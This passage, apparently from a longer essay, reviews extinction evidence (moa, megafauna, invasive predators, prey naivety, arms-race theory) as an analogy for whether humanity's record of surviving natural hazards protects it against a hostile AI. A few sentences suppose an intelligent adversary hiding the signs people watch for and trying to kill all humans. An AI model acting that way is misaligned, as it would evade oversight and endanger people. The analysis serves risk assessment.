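No species more capable than humans has ever threatened humanity, but humans have threatened many less capable species. These animals had survived ice ages, droughts and eruptions before people arrived, often bringing rats, cats or dogs. Their fate is the closest available test of whether surviving natural catastrophes predicts surviving an opponent, because the same species faced both.

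None of the new predators was trying to exterminate a species. People hunted for meat, and rats ate eggs for food. Hunters still count as adaptive adversaries, but they are a milder test than an opponent trying to kill every animal.

### The moa of New Zealand

Moa were wingless birds that lived only in New Zealand, with nine species ranging from about 12 to about 250 kilograms. They survived the last glacial period and the Oruanui eruption of the Taupo volcano 25,400 years ago. The eruption was the region's largest in more than 300,000 years, and it destroyed or buried the vegetation across nearly all of the central North Island. Ash also fell on much of the rest of the country, and even two centimetres of ash can strip a forest of leaves for a year.

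Holdaway (2022), in *Moa, climate, and eruptions*, used radiocarbon dates on bones from caves around Waitomo, in the western North Island, to work out which moa lived there before and after the eruption. Before it, the caves trapped *Anomalopteryx didiformis*, a fairly small moa that lived in lowland rain forest, but afterwards they trapped *Euryapteryx curtus*, another moa that preferred dry shrubland. The forest species did not return until about 13,000 years ago, some 12,000 years after the eruption.

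Only two of the dated forest moa from Waitomo are older than the eruption, so the timing of the change is approximate. The cold climate probably also slowed the forest's return. But the forest species later came back, so it must have survived somewhere else. The eruption's damage lasted thousands of years but was limited to one area.

Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in the late 13th century. An earlier genetic study had argued that eruptions or disease caused moa numbers to collapse before people came. If moa were already dying out, their extinction would be poor evidence about new predators. Allentoft, Heller and colleagues tested this possibility in *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization*, using DNA from 281 moa of four species. The birds came from five South Island sites within 10 kilometres of each other, and most had lived in the 4,000 years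 before the extinction.

A population that stays small for many generations loses genetic diversity, because rare variants disappear by chance when few animals breed. Allentoft and colleagues found no such loss in any of the four species. They estimated that *Dinornis robustus*, one of the giant moa, numbered about 25,000 when people arrived and was possibly still increasing. That figure is very uncertain, but a separate ecological model gave 14,100, which is the same order of magnitude.

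All nine species of moa were gone within one or two centuries of human settlement. This was too fast to leave any trace in their DNA, so the DNA evidence could also have missed a sudden natural collapse just before people landed. But such a collapse would have had to strike nine species with different habitats at almost the same time as the settlers arrived. Archaeological sites also show that the settlers killed moa in large numbers.

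A forecast based on natural hazards would have been badly wrong. At the highest natural rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals, 1.8 per million years, the expected number of extinctions among the nine species in 200 years would have been

9 × 200 × 1.8 / 1,000,000 = 0.003

New Zealand has lost 40–50% of its native bird species, including moa, since people arrived, according to *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals*.

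### Large mammals on the continents

Moa died out on islands, where they had nowhere to go to escape a new predator. Most mammoths, ground sloths and giant wombats also died out, even though they had whole continents to live on, so the danger does not seem to be limited to islands.

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed at least a tonne and lived at some time in roughly the past 50,000 years. Only 11 survived to the year 1000: three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two relatives of cattle. The other 46 died out, compared with the about five we would expect in that time at the natural rate used above.

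Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. For about the last million years, the climate had swung between long glacial periods and shorter warm ones, and several earlier glacial periods had larger ice sheets or more severe cooling than the most recent one. Earlier climate changes did cause extinctions, for example among European trees and Atlantic molluscs, but not disproportionately among large animals.

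The timing also points away from climate as the main cause, because the losses came at very different times in different places:

| Place | When large animals disappeared (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | Mostly 60,000 to 40,000 |
| The Americas | From 20,000–15,000, continuing until 7,000–5,000 |
| California's Channel Islands | About 13,000 |
| Sardinia | About 7,500 |
| The Antilles | About 4,000 |
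| New Caledonia | About 3,000 |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 |
| New Zealand | About 600 |

A worldwide change in climate should not have spared the Antilles for thousands of years after extinctions began on the mainland. The spread of people explains the order of extinctions much better, because people reached most of these islands late.

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, statistically compared climate change and humans as explanations for the extinctions. They listed 177 mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms that disappeared worldwide, or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They then calculated the share of its large mammals that each of 229 regions had lost. To explain the differences between regions, they used the change in temperature and rainfall since the coldest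 part of the last glacial period, and how long each region's animals had lived alongside hominins.

The history of hominins alone explained 64% of the variation between regions, and climate alone explained 20%. Putting both in one model improved only slightly on the hominin model. The losses were greater where the shared history was shorter:

| History of hominins in the region | Where | Share of large mammals lost |
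|---|---|---|
| Hominins evolved there | Sub-Saharan Africa | 13% at most |
| Earlier humans, such as *Homo erectus* or Neanderthals, came before *Homo sapiens* | Most of Europe and Asia | Usually in between, but very varied |
| *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive | The Americas and Australia | Over 30% almost everywhere, and 78% in Uruguay |

Climate helped to explain the losses of large mammals only in Europe and Asia. South America and sub-Saharan Africa went through similar changes in climate, but South America had some of the worst losses in the world and sub-Saharan Africa had the mildest. California lost 21 species, more than half its large mammals, even though its climate changed relatively little.

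Neighbouring regions share many species, so the 229 regions are not independent tests. Sandom and colleagues allowed for this and still found the link with hominin history. The reason for the link is less certain. African animals may have adapted as hunters slowly improved, in which case species elsewhere died out because they were naive. Other possible explanations are that the most vulnerable African species died out earlier or that disease kept human numbers down in Africa.

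Animals on every continent had lived through repeated glacial cycles, but this did not prevent severe losses. A long history with hominins predicted survival far better. A survival record does seem to be useful evidence when it comes from facing the threat in question, or a weaker version of it.

### A forecast from the climate record

Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, found that the new predator also harmed the large mammals alive today, including the 11 surviving giants. They estimated past population sizes from the genomes of 139 living species of large mammal. On average, populations fell by about 3% between a million and 50,000 years ago, then by about 89% in the last 50,000 years.

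They also ran a test very close to the question here. They measured how each species' population had responded to temperature and rainfall between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, then used that relationship to predict its population over the last 100,000 years. The predictions were good for the first 25,000 of those years and became steadily worse, with the largest errors in the most recent 25,000. The most accurate of all the models they compared used only the arrival of modern humans.

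So 640,000 years of data on how these species coped with climate poorly predicted how they would fare against a new kind of threat. The estimates have the same weakness as the evidence for the supposed human bottleneck 900,000 years ago, because a population that splits can look like one that shrinks. These results also aren't fully independent of the others, because the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning co-authored all three studies of large mammals described so far.

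### The case for climate

Other researchers give climate a larger role. Some point to bursts of rapid warming between 56,000 and 12,000 years ago, while others point to a long drying of Australia that may have passed a critical threshold. In North America, the extinctions coincided with both severe climate change and human arrival, so timing alone cannot separate the causes. Researchers who doubt that humans caused the extinctions also argue that archaeologists have found too few sites where people killed the extinct animals.

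If they are right, a natural hazard killed many of these species, so they failed the first half of the test. But then it is hard to explain why the same lineages survived earlier climate swings that were as bad or worse. Svenning and colleagues also note that many of the lost species lived into the fairly stable climate of the last 11,700 years. Kill sites should be rare even if humans hunted these species to extinction, since few bones survive for so long.

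Australia is the hardest case for both sides. Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, analysed 659 fossil dates for 16 groups of large animals. The most recent fossil found is almost never from the last animal that lived, so they estimated statistically when each group disappeared. They estimated that people arrived 55,600 years ago and that extinctions peaked 42,100 years ago, which implies about 13,500 years of coexistence, with an uncertainty range of about 7,300 to 19,000 years.

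None of the six climate measures matched the timing of the extinctions. Conditions were drier between 100,000 and 80,000 years ago, when all 16 groups were still alive. But the estimated dates for the five earliest extinctions lie between 61,000 and 51,000 years ago, so a few may have happened before people arrived.

Such a long overlap differs sharply from what happened to moa, and it rules out a rapid slaughter across the whole continent. People could still have been the cause, because a very small yearly loss is enough to wipe out a species. A population of a million animals that shrank by 0.1% a year would fall to a single animal in about 13,800 years, and no hunter would notice the change in a lifetime. A real population might recover as it thinned, since the survivors would have more food and hunters might turn to easier prey. But large animals that breed slowly struggle to make up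 even small extra losses.

Direct evidence from Australia is still limited because nobody has found a clear kill site there. The later paper *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* (Saltré, Chadoeuf and colleagues, 2019) also gives climate more weight. In about 19% of the south-east, large animals seem to have disappeared before people arrived, and changes in rainfall, fresh water and desert cover explained the timing. In the rest, the direction in which the losses spread matched a combination of human movement and access to fresh water, but no model could explain their timing.

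Australia has fewer than one dated archaeological site per 4,000 square kilometres, so people may have reached some of these places earlier than the record suggests. Even so, climate probably eliminated some local populations. Australia is therefore weaker evidence than New Zealand that a new predator can wipe out species that withstand natural hazards.

### Islands since 1500

The causes of more recent extinctions are clearer. Doherty, Glen and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss*, linked invasive mammalian predators such as cats and rats to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species. These 142 extinctions are 58% of modern extinctions in the three groups. The predators may not have been the only cause in each case.

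Islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but account for 75% of known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* (Holmes, Spatz and colleagues, 2019). That is more than 50 times as many extinctions per unit of area as on the continents, although the comparison exaggerates the danger to island species because islands have many species that live nowhere else.

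The geographic pattern is the same today. The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction* notes that the regions where these predators threaten the most species are all dominated by islands. They threaten comparatively few species on the continents of Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas.

The totals since 1500 also leave out many earlier extinctions. Fossils suggest that about 2,000 bird species, most of them rails, disappeared from Pacific islands after people arrived, and *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* dates most of these losses to before 1500.

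### Predators, fire and lost habitat

People who bring predators to an island also burn and clear forest, plant crops and introduce diseases, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from animals being eaten.

Uninhabited islands partly avoid this problem. McCreless, Huff and colleagues (2016), in *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, studied 2,656 island populations of threatened or extinct vertebrates, a quarter of which had disappeared since 1500. More than half of the 1,024 islands were uninhabited. On those islands, rats were associated with a higher risk for amphibians, reptiles, flying birds and flightless mammals, and cats with a much higher risk for flightless birds. Predators therefore seem to do serious harm even without farms and towns, although people made things worse on the larger islands, where they had settled.

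Stronger evidence comes from removing the predators. People have tried more than 1,200 times to eradicate invasive mammals from islands, and Holmes and colleagues report clear evidence that native species recovered afterwards.

Hunting probably contributed more than fire and habitat change to the decline of the large mammals. In north-eastern Australia, large animals declined before the vegetation changed, which suggests that their disappearance helped to change the vegetation. Habitat loss also cannot easily explain why large animals suffered so much more than small ones.

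A new species can cause extinctions by hunting, changing the land or bringing other animals with it. According to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to drive native species extinct.

### Which species were most vulnerable?

Being large was a serious disadvantage on the continents, where very few mammals weighing 1 to 9 kilograms died out. Large animals tend to breed slowly, so extra deaths soon outnumber births. Most mammal species survived the arrival of people, which counts against using these extinctions to argue that a new adversary destroys everything it meets.

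Like the lost species, humans breed slowly, but they are far more numerous. There are now more than 300,000 people for every *Dinornis robustus* that was alive when settlers reached New Zealand. Killing one in a thousand of those birds each year would have meant about 25 deaths a year. The same rate among humans would mean about eight million, which people would almost certainly notice.

A small range was a disadvantage on islands, where the prey had few places to hide. McCreless and colleagues found that rats did more harm to some groups on small islands, probably for this reason. But amphibians, reptiles, bats and flightless birds were at greater risk on large islands, perhaps because large islands tend to have more people.

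On the continents, even species with wide ranges or varied diets died out. Scimitar cats lived from Alaska to Texas. *Notiomastodon*, a South American relative of elephants, ate grass in some places and leaves in others. In North America, species with small ranges did not die out disproportionately often. People credit humanity's survival partly to wide dispersal and adaptability, but neither trait helped these animals much against an opponent that was just as widespread and more adaptable.

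Campaigns against invasive mammals show that dispersal does help when a species has spread beyond its opponent's reach. Rats breed fast, eat almost anything and live nearly everywhere, so they are very robust to natural hazards. Yet about 85% of attempts to eradicate rats or other invasive mammals from an island succeed. These campaigns try to kill every member of a population, which makes them closer than moa hunting to the attack that people fear from a hostile AI. But island size and the number of human residents still limit where the campaigns can work, and nobody is close to eradicating rats worldwide.

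Some species survived because people valued them, and their record of surviving ice ages mattered very little. The aurochs survives only in its domesticated form, cattle. Conservation prevented at least 31 bird extinctions in the last century, and the number of European bison has grown more than 160-fold since the 1960s.

### The species missing from the test

Species that natural disasters had killed were already gone when people arrived, so nobody can tell how they would have fared against people.

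Suppose there were once 100 species of giant plant-eater and natural disasters killed 43 of them, leaving the 57 that met modern humans. Of these 57, 11 survived, or 19%. If none of the 43 could have survived people, then only 11% of the original 100 could have. Learning that a species had survived natural disasters would then raise its estimated chance of surviving people from 11% to 19%. If the 43 would have survived people at the same rate as the 57, learning this would not change the estimate.

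The extinctions therefore show that a record of surviving natural catastrophes can be a poor guarantee of surviving a new predator, though they cannot show that the record is worthless. In both this example and the real figures, four in five of the giant species that had survived nature did not survive people. That figure is not an estimate of humanity's risk, because people are much more numerous than those animals were and can understand what is happening to them.

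Earlier encounters with people also eliminated the most vulnerable species. Europe and much of Asia have lost few birds since 1500, perhaps because the birds that could not live alongside people had disappeared long before. Surviving one opponent prepares a species better for the next than surviving an eruption does, but it was not always enough. Many Pacific birds survived the arrival of Polynesians but died out after Europeans brought more hunting, more forest clearance and new animals.

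## How much of the damage is due to prey that do not know the predator?

New predators may have wiped out so many species because the prey failed to recognise them as dangerous or to respond effectively, which biologists call prey naivety. If naivety explains most of the damage, the extinctions are less worrying for humans, who can work out that something is dangerous before it has hurt anyone. But if the predators won because they were better hunters, or because there were so many of them, recognising the danger would have helped the prey much less.

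### Three levels of naivety

In 2007 the ecologists Peter Banks and Chris Dickman divided prey naivety into three levels, which Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015) summarise in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*. At the first level, prey do not recognise the predator as a threat. At the second, they recognise it but respond in the wrong way. At the third, they respond in the right way, but the predator hunts too well for them to escape.

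The Asian shore crab, a recent arrival on the Atlantic coast of North America, illustrates the first two levels. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* found that the local clams it eats did not recognise it as a predator, and that the crab itself recognised a local predator but did not respond effectively. When the researchers tethered crabs on the shore for 24 hours, predators ate every Asian shore crab but only one crab from each of two more established species.

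Island foxes in California are an example of the third level. They changed their habits after golden eagles arrived but still declined, according to Twining, Lawton and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*.

"Naivety" is an odd word for the third level, since these prey recognise the predator. Sometimes the problem is the animal's body. The kakapo, a flightless New Zealand parrot, nests on the ground and has mating calls that are easy to locate. Even if it recognised a stoat as a predator, it could not fly away. *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) puts the kakapo population at 126.

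### How much more damage do new predators do?

Salo, Korpimäki and colleagues (2007), in *Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators to prey populations*, pooled 80 field experiments in which researchers changed the number of predators in an area and measured how the prey responded. Alien predators, which people had introduced from elsewhere, had twice the impact of native ones.

The effect was strongest on mainlands, mainly because of very large effects in Australia. If naivety were the cause, we would expect the largest effects on islands, where many prey have evolved with few predators. Pälvi Salo's doctoral thesis, *On lethal and nonlethal impacts of native, alien and intraguild predators* (2009), discusses the reasons. All the mainland experiments on alien predators came from Australia, which is in some ways more like a huge island. Eurasia, Africa and the Americas have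 often exchanged species, so prey there have met similar kinds of predator. Australia's marsupials had never faced placental carnivores, such as dogs, cats and foxes, until people brought them.

Australia's size may also have kept vulnerable prey alive long enough to be studied. Researchers quoted in Mongabay's *invasive predators more harmful to biodiversity than native predators* (2007) suggest that its large land mass left room for refuges, which may have saved some populations from extinction. On a small island, equally vulnerable prey might have died out before anyone could do an experiment. The experiments can only measure the effect on prey that still exist, so they do not contradict the heavy losses on islands.

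Paolucci, MacIsaac and Ricciardi (2013), in *Origin matters*, made a broader comparison that included plant-eaters, invertebrates, lakes and seas. Using 62 studies published in 2010 and 2011, they found that alien consumers had 2.4 times the effect of native ones, with no significant difference between islands and mainlands. This is a ratio of logarithms, so it does not mean 2.4 times as many deaths. On continents, native consumers reduced the species they fed on by about 27% on average, and alien ones by about 59%.

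This evidence has weaknesses too. When Paolucci and colleagues counted only experiments, the reductions were 41% and 64%, and the difference could have been due to chance. Only three of their studies compared native and alien consumers in the same place. The two groups can also differ in ways unrelated to their origin. In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance*, which used UK data, all the native predators were birds and all the non-native ones were mammals.

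Taken at face value, both comparisons suggest that a native predator would have had roughly half the impact measured for an alien one. Prey not knowing the predator may explain some or all of the other half. This could have mattered more for species that are already extinct, which experiments can't include.

### Do prey fail to recognise new predators?

*Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* (Hollander and Bourdeau, 2016) measured how shellfish react to predators, which neither of the previous analyses did. Many snails, mussels and clams change their shells, growth or behaviour when they detect a predator nearby. Across 274 experiments, these defences changed by an average of 1.01 standard deviations in response to native predators, but only 0.25 in response to non-native ones.

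Mussels and other bivalves responded weakly to non-native predators, and snails showed no clear response. But 81% of the experiments with non-native predators used the green crab, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to other predators.

Small mammals seem to do much better. *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022) combined 134 experiments on how 36 species reacted to the smell of predators such as cats and foxes. The average response was 0.6 standard deviations for both native and introduced predators, even though the introduced ones had lived alongside their prey for less than 200 years. The response did not depend on how closely an introduced predator resembled the native ones.

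A later study of foxes found much the same. In *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*, Wooster and colleagues (2024) tested small mammals in the deserts of Australia, where foxes are introduced, and of Israel and North America, where they are native. All became more vigilant when they smelled a fox. The Australian animals reduced their time at food patches the most, although they ate no less.

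The difference between shellfish and mammals fits a wider pattern. Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*, pooled 40 studies and found that prey were naive about introduced predators in seas and fresh water but not on land. They estimated that naivety takes around 200 generations to wear off. Wallach and colleagues found no such gradual change, perhaps because they excluded prey that had not lived with the predator.

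Wallach and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the idea that prey need long coevolution to recognise a predator. They may be right about the mammals alive today, but these descend from animals that survived the first encounter, and most of the species studied are not threatened. The researchers accept that naivety may have contributed to past extinctions. Their experiments also mainly test the first level of naivety, and an animal that is wary of a cat's smell may still run the wrong way or be too slow.

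### How prey lose and regain recognition

Prey can lose their wariness quickly. Watching for predators leaves an animal less time to eat, so where there are no predators, natural selection favours animals that pay less attention. Tammar wallabies, a small kind of kangaroo, lost some of their defences after 130 years without predators in New Zealand. Northern quolls, cat-sized marsupial carnivores, became less responsive to the smell of dingoes and cats after only 13 years on an island that had neither.

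Prey can keep their defences against an absent predator if other predators remain. Carthey and Blumstein describe tammar wallabies on islands without predatory mammals. Wallabies that lived with other kinds of predator could still recognise mammalian ones, while those with no predators rapidly lost this ability. *An island bird community retains anti-predator behavior* (2025) describes tests on 11 bird species on Santa Rosa Island in California, where scrub-jays, which prey on nests, disappeared long ago. The birds were about as vigilant towards model jays as towards ravens, which they still knew.

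Prey can also quickly relearn to recognize predators. North American moose that had lived without wolves and bears for decades reacted less to these predators' sounds and smells, and were easier to kill when the predators first returned. But a 2001 study by Joel Berger and colleagues found that the moose became wary again within a generation. Carthey and Blumstein give the example of cow elk that learned after losing a calf.

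Moose had to relearn an old predator, but bandicoots, which are rabbit-sized marsupials, faced new ones. Carthey and Banks surveyed Sydney residents for *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* (2012) and found that bandicoots avoided gardens with dogs but not gardens with cats. European settlers had brought both animals about 200 years earlier, but dingoes, close relatives of dogs, had lived in mainland Australia for about 4,000 years.

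Dingoes never reached Tasmania, so its bandicoots offer a test of whether dingoes explain the difference. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs* (Frank, Carthey and Banks, 2016) surveyed 548 residents of Hobart. Bandicoots there were just as likely to visit gardens with dogs or cats as gardens without, even though residents reported more than 25 cases of pets killing bandicoots. This suggests that 200 years was not enough for bandicoots to learn to avoid these predators, but the evidence is indirect. The residents chose to take part, and the bandicoots in the two cities were mostly of different species.

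Experience of one predator can also prepare prey for a similar one. Smith, Dickman and Banks (2017), in *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*, removed introduced black rats from four sites in Sydney and compared the number of garden skinks, a small lizard, with that at four sites where rats remained. They caught about half as many skinks where rats remained. They found this was about the impact of a native predator, using the results of Salo and colleagues as a benchmark.

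Australia has had native rats for over a million years, so the skinks may have been prepared for black rats. In New Zealand, where reptiles evolved without predatory mammals, one similar-sized skink became 30 times as numerous after people controlled rats. But the difference in Sydney narrowly missed statistical significance, and evidence from Pacific islands is mixed on whether living with one rat species prepares skinks for another. Smith and colleagues cite a finding that skinks avoided black rats on an island where Pacific rats had lived for about 3,000 years. Frank and colleagues cite a finding that Pacific island skinks reacted to the smell of Pacific rats but not black rats.

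### Exposing prey to cats on purpose

Conservationists often protect threatened animals from predators by keeping them on islands or behind fences. This saves the animals but can make them more naive. When people release them elsewhere, foxes and cats often kill them. These two predators caused about 80% of the failed mammal introductions in Australia. Moseby and colleagues therefore proposed exposing wild prey to small, controlled numbers of real predators. The prey could learn from encounters they survived, and natural selection would favour those that were better at escaping.

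Researchers in central Australia have exposed burrowing bettongs, small relatives of kangaroos, to cats. Wallach and colleagues report that bettongs living with cats became warier within 18 months, and larger and faster within four years. They also responded to the smell of a cat, while bettongs with no experience of cats did not. In the wild, the greater bilby, another threatened marsupial, also responds to the smell of cats.

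These changes should help, but they are only indirect evidence that more animals will survive. Moseby and colleagues noted in 2015 that most earlier training programmes had measured changes in behaviour before release, and few had compared the survival of trained and untrained animals. One programme improved the survival of houbara bustards, a desert bird, by exposing them to live predators. But in all the successful cases the team knew of, the captive-bred animals had learned to avoid native predators rather than introduced ones.

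### Predator numbers and places to hide

Introduced predators can also do more harm because there are more of them. They may have left behind the competitors, parasites and larger predators that kept their numbers down, and they may find plenty of other food.

People brought cats to Macquarie Island, between New Zealand and Antarctica, soon after its discovery in 1810, and the island's parakeets lived alongside them for decades. In 1879 people introduced rabbits, which fed both the cats and the wekas, large flightless birds introduced a few years earlier. The cats and wekas became much more numerous, and by 1890 the parakeets were extinct. Naivety may have made the parakeets vulnerable, but it can't explain why they died out then, because they had no less experience of cats in 1880 than in 1820.

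Refuges can also let prey survive across a large landscape even when they are defenceless locally, as Twining and colleagues point out. In Scotland, introduced American mink eliminate water voles where there are rabbits to support the mink, but the voles persist far from rabbits, where mink rarely hunt. Dispersal could similarly help humans if some places were not worth an adversary's effort.

Predator numbers and refuges explain only part of the damage. Single cats have ruined attempts to reintroduce threatened mammals in Australia, even after intensive control had made cats rare. Some researchers think no number of introduced predators is safe for kangaroos and their relatives. If one or two predators can do so much damage, the prey must be doing badly in each encounter.

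Squirrels in Ireland provide better evidence about naivety, because two species face the same predator. The pine marten, a native relative of the weasel, recovered after people stopped persecuting it. Between 2007 and 2019, its range in Ireland grew by 205%, the range of the native red squirrel grew by 52%, and that of the introduced North American grey squirrel shrank by 41%. Twining and colleagues think martens catch more grey squirrels because the greys did not evolve with them.

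The number of martens alone cannot explain why red squirrels increased and grey squirrels declined. But the two species may differ in other ways that affect how easily martens catch them. Red squirrels also benefit when grey squirrels decline, because the greys compete with them and spread disease.

*Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* (Sih, Bolnick and colleagues, 2010) notes that an introduced predator may also be naive, and so bad at catching unfamiliar prey and avoiding its own new enemies. Some introduced predators fail to establish themselves. A new adversary might likewise misjudge people at first, although an AI system trained on a vast amount of human writing would probably be less likely to.

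### What humans can do that prey cannot

Animals can learn about a new predator from each other, but usually some of them have to get hurt first. Pupfish from isolated desert springs can learn to recognise a predator from chemicals that leak from the damaged skin of other fish. Humans can recognise a threat before it has harmed anyone, as biologists did when they called for a halt to research on mirror bacteria. A warning can also reach most of humanity within days, whereas moose may have to learn about wolves one valley at a time.

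This largely addresses the first level of naivety, but prey can still fail to recognize a predator. Sih and colleagues explain that prey can rely on broad signs of danger, such as any large moving object, or on specific ones, such as the smell of a particular fish. Relying on broad signs causes many false alarms, but prey that rely on specific ones can miss a new predator completely. Prey that have trouble escaping once attacked do better to rely on broad signs, because missing a predator harms them more than fleeing unnecessarily.

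People deciding how seriously to take an unfamiliar technology face the same choice. If the worst outcome is extinction, there is a strong case for accepting some false alarms, but too many would waste resources and could lead people to ignore the next warning. People also disagree about which threats are real, as the sceptical and concerned forecasters did about AI. Unlike a cat, which cannot choose to lose its scent, an intelligent adversary could hide the signs people were looking for.

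Foresight only partly solves the second-level problem of responding wrongly. People can plan a response, test parts of it and change it when it fails, but they cannot be sure it will work against an opponent they have never faced. Even after training against the ring attack, the Go program KataGo lost to new versions of it. People have a better chance of correcting a wrong response if the first failure is small, as it was for the elk that lost a calf.

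At the third level, recognising the danger sooner does not make up for being outmatched. Humans, unlike kakapo, can improve their odds by inventing new defences, but a capable adversary could improve as well.

Foresight can help people avoid a contest they could not win. Keeping rats off an island protects birds that would have no defence against them, and it is usually much easier than removing the rats later. But people have to act on the warning before the rats arrive.

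## What does arms-race theory say about who survives?

In an arms race, each side's improvement puts pressure on the other to improve. Prey that survive a predator's arrival can enter one, because the prey that escape and the predators that still catch them leave more young. Biologists have theories about which side gets ahead and when the race ends in extinction. These theories also suggest how much a species' long history should count as evidence that it will survive.

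### Are old species safer?

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen found that groups of organisms do not become more likely to die out as they get older. He had set out to show that they do, using the lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, Van Valen wrote that among organisms with similar ways of life, a group's probability of extinction stays roughly constant whatever the group's age. Several journals rejected the original paper, so he founded one to publish it, according to Solé (2022) in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*.

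At a constant rate of 1.8 extinctions per million years, the highest natural rate for mammals used earlier, half the species in a group would disappear in about 385,000 years, and half of the rest would disappear in the next 385,000. A species that survived the first period would be no more likely than a new species to survive the next 385,000 years.

Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are evidence that its extinction rate has been low. But if Van Valen was right, surviving that long has not made it any safer than it was at the start.

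Van Valen's explanation was that other species keep adapting too. Biologists had tended to picture evolution as climbing a hill, with a species improving until it suited its surroundings and then largely stopping. *Running with the Red Queen*, a review of later research, explains that this picture holds if the surroundings are mostly physical, since climate and landscape usually change slowly. Predators, parasites and competitors can change fast, so a species has to keep adapting to do no worse than before. In a line quoted in *Do species age?*, Van Valen wrote that "no species can ever win, and new adversaries grinningly replace the losers". He called the idea the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in one place.

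Later studies found that age often does affect extinction risk, though not always in the same direction. Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues (*Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, 2025) examined 145 million years of shark and ray fossils and found that young species were more likely to die out, especially those less than 4 million years old. Other studies they review found that young species were also at greater risk among bryozoans, ammonoids and mammalian carnivores, but that old species were at greater risk among trilobites and North American mammals.

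Humans are a young species compared with sharks, but this may not matter much. Young species are probably at risk partly because they have small populations and narrow ranges, and humans now have neither.

Results from mass extinctions are more worrying for anyone who relies on a long record of survival. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that an insect lineage's age made no difference to its risk of extinction in the stable periods before and after the crisis of about 252 million years ago. During the worst of the crisis, older lineages were much more likely to die out. The researchers speculate that these insects had adapted to the conditions that the crisis destroyed. Kocáková and colleagues cite a similar shift in graptolites, which were small colonial sea animals, but sharks and rays showed no such shift.

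### Rivals or climate?

Some palaeontologists think physical change explains extinction better than the Red Queen does. In their alternative, the Court Jester model, species rarely die out or evolve much except when the climate or landscape changes unexpectedly. Solé cites a study of land mammals over the past 66 million years that strongly favours the Red Queen, but other studies find a mixture of causes.

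The palaeontologist Michael Benton argued in 2009 that each model is right at a different scale. According to the University of Bristol's summary of his argument, competition and predation shape ecosystems locally and over short periods, while climate, oceans and the movement of continents shape larger patterns over thousands and millions of years.

A typical group of mammals spreads, peaks and then declines. In *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth (2017) asked what coincides with the peak and what coincides with the end for genera, the groups one level above species. They measured competition by the average number of genera at each fossil site, and the environment by the average height of the animals' tooth crowns, which reflects how productive the vegetation was. The figures below are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and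 0 is no relationship.

| Fossil record | Peak and competition | Peak and environment | Extinction and competition | Extinction and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Europe | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Turkana Basin, East Africa | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Random simulation of the same length as North America's record | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.14 | 0.12 |

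In North America and Europe, competition is mostly linked to when a genus stops spreading, and the environment to when it disappears. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest that Van Valen's law may really describe when groups peak. The evidence is thin, because the three records cover only 18, 13 and 6 periods, and in the shortest one all the variables are correlated with each other. Crowding at a fossil site also measures competitors, which are a milder kind of opponent than a new predator.

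If they are right, a rival can push a species into decline, and a drought or cold spell can then kill off the rest. Humanity's record of surviving natural hazards would then be less reassuring. A population of eight billion would probably survive almost any drought, but if an adversary left only a few thousand people alive, hazards that had stopped threatening the species could again wipe it out.

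### Running for life or for dinner

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs suggested that one possible advantage in an arms race comes from unequal stakes. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses goes hungry and can try again. Natural selection should therefore act more strongly on rabbits and keep them ahead. They called this the life–dinner principle.

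It is less encouraging than it sounds for humans facing an opponent that could kill them all, because selection depends on how often animals meet as well as on what they stand to lose each time. In 1982 Dawkins proposed a second principle, the rare-enemy principle, which favors rare predators. If there are few foxes, most rabbits never meet one and gain little from being fast, while every fox has to catch rabbits.

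*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) combines the two principles in one model. Suppose each predator attacks ten times a year and half its attacks succeed. Prey and predators die from other causes at a rate of 0.5 a year, and predators also die of hunger at a rate of 0.1 a year. The table shows how much longer an animal could expect to live if its own success rate in these encounters rose by one percentage point.

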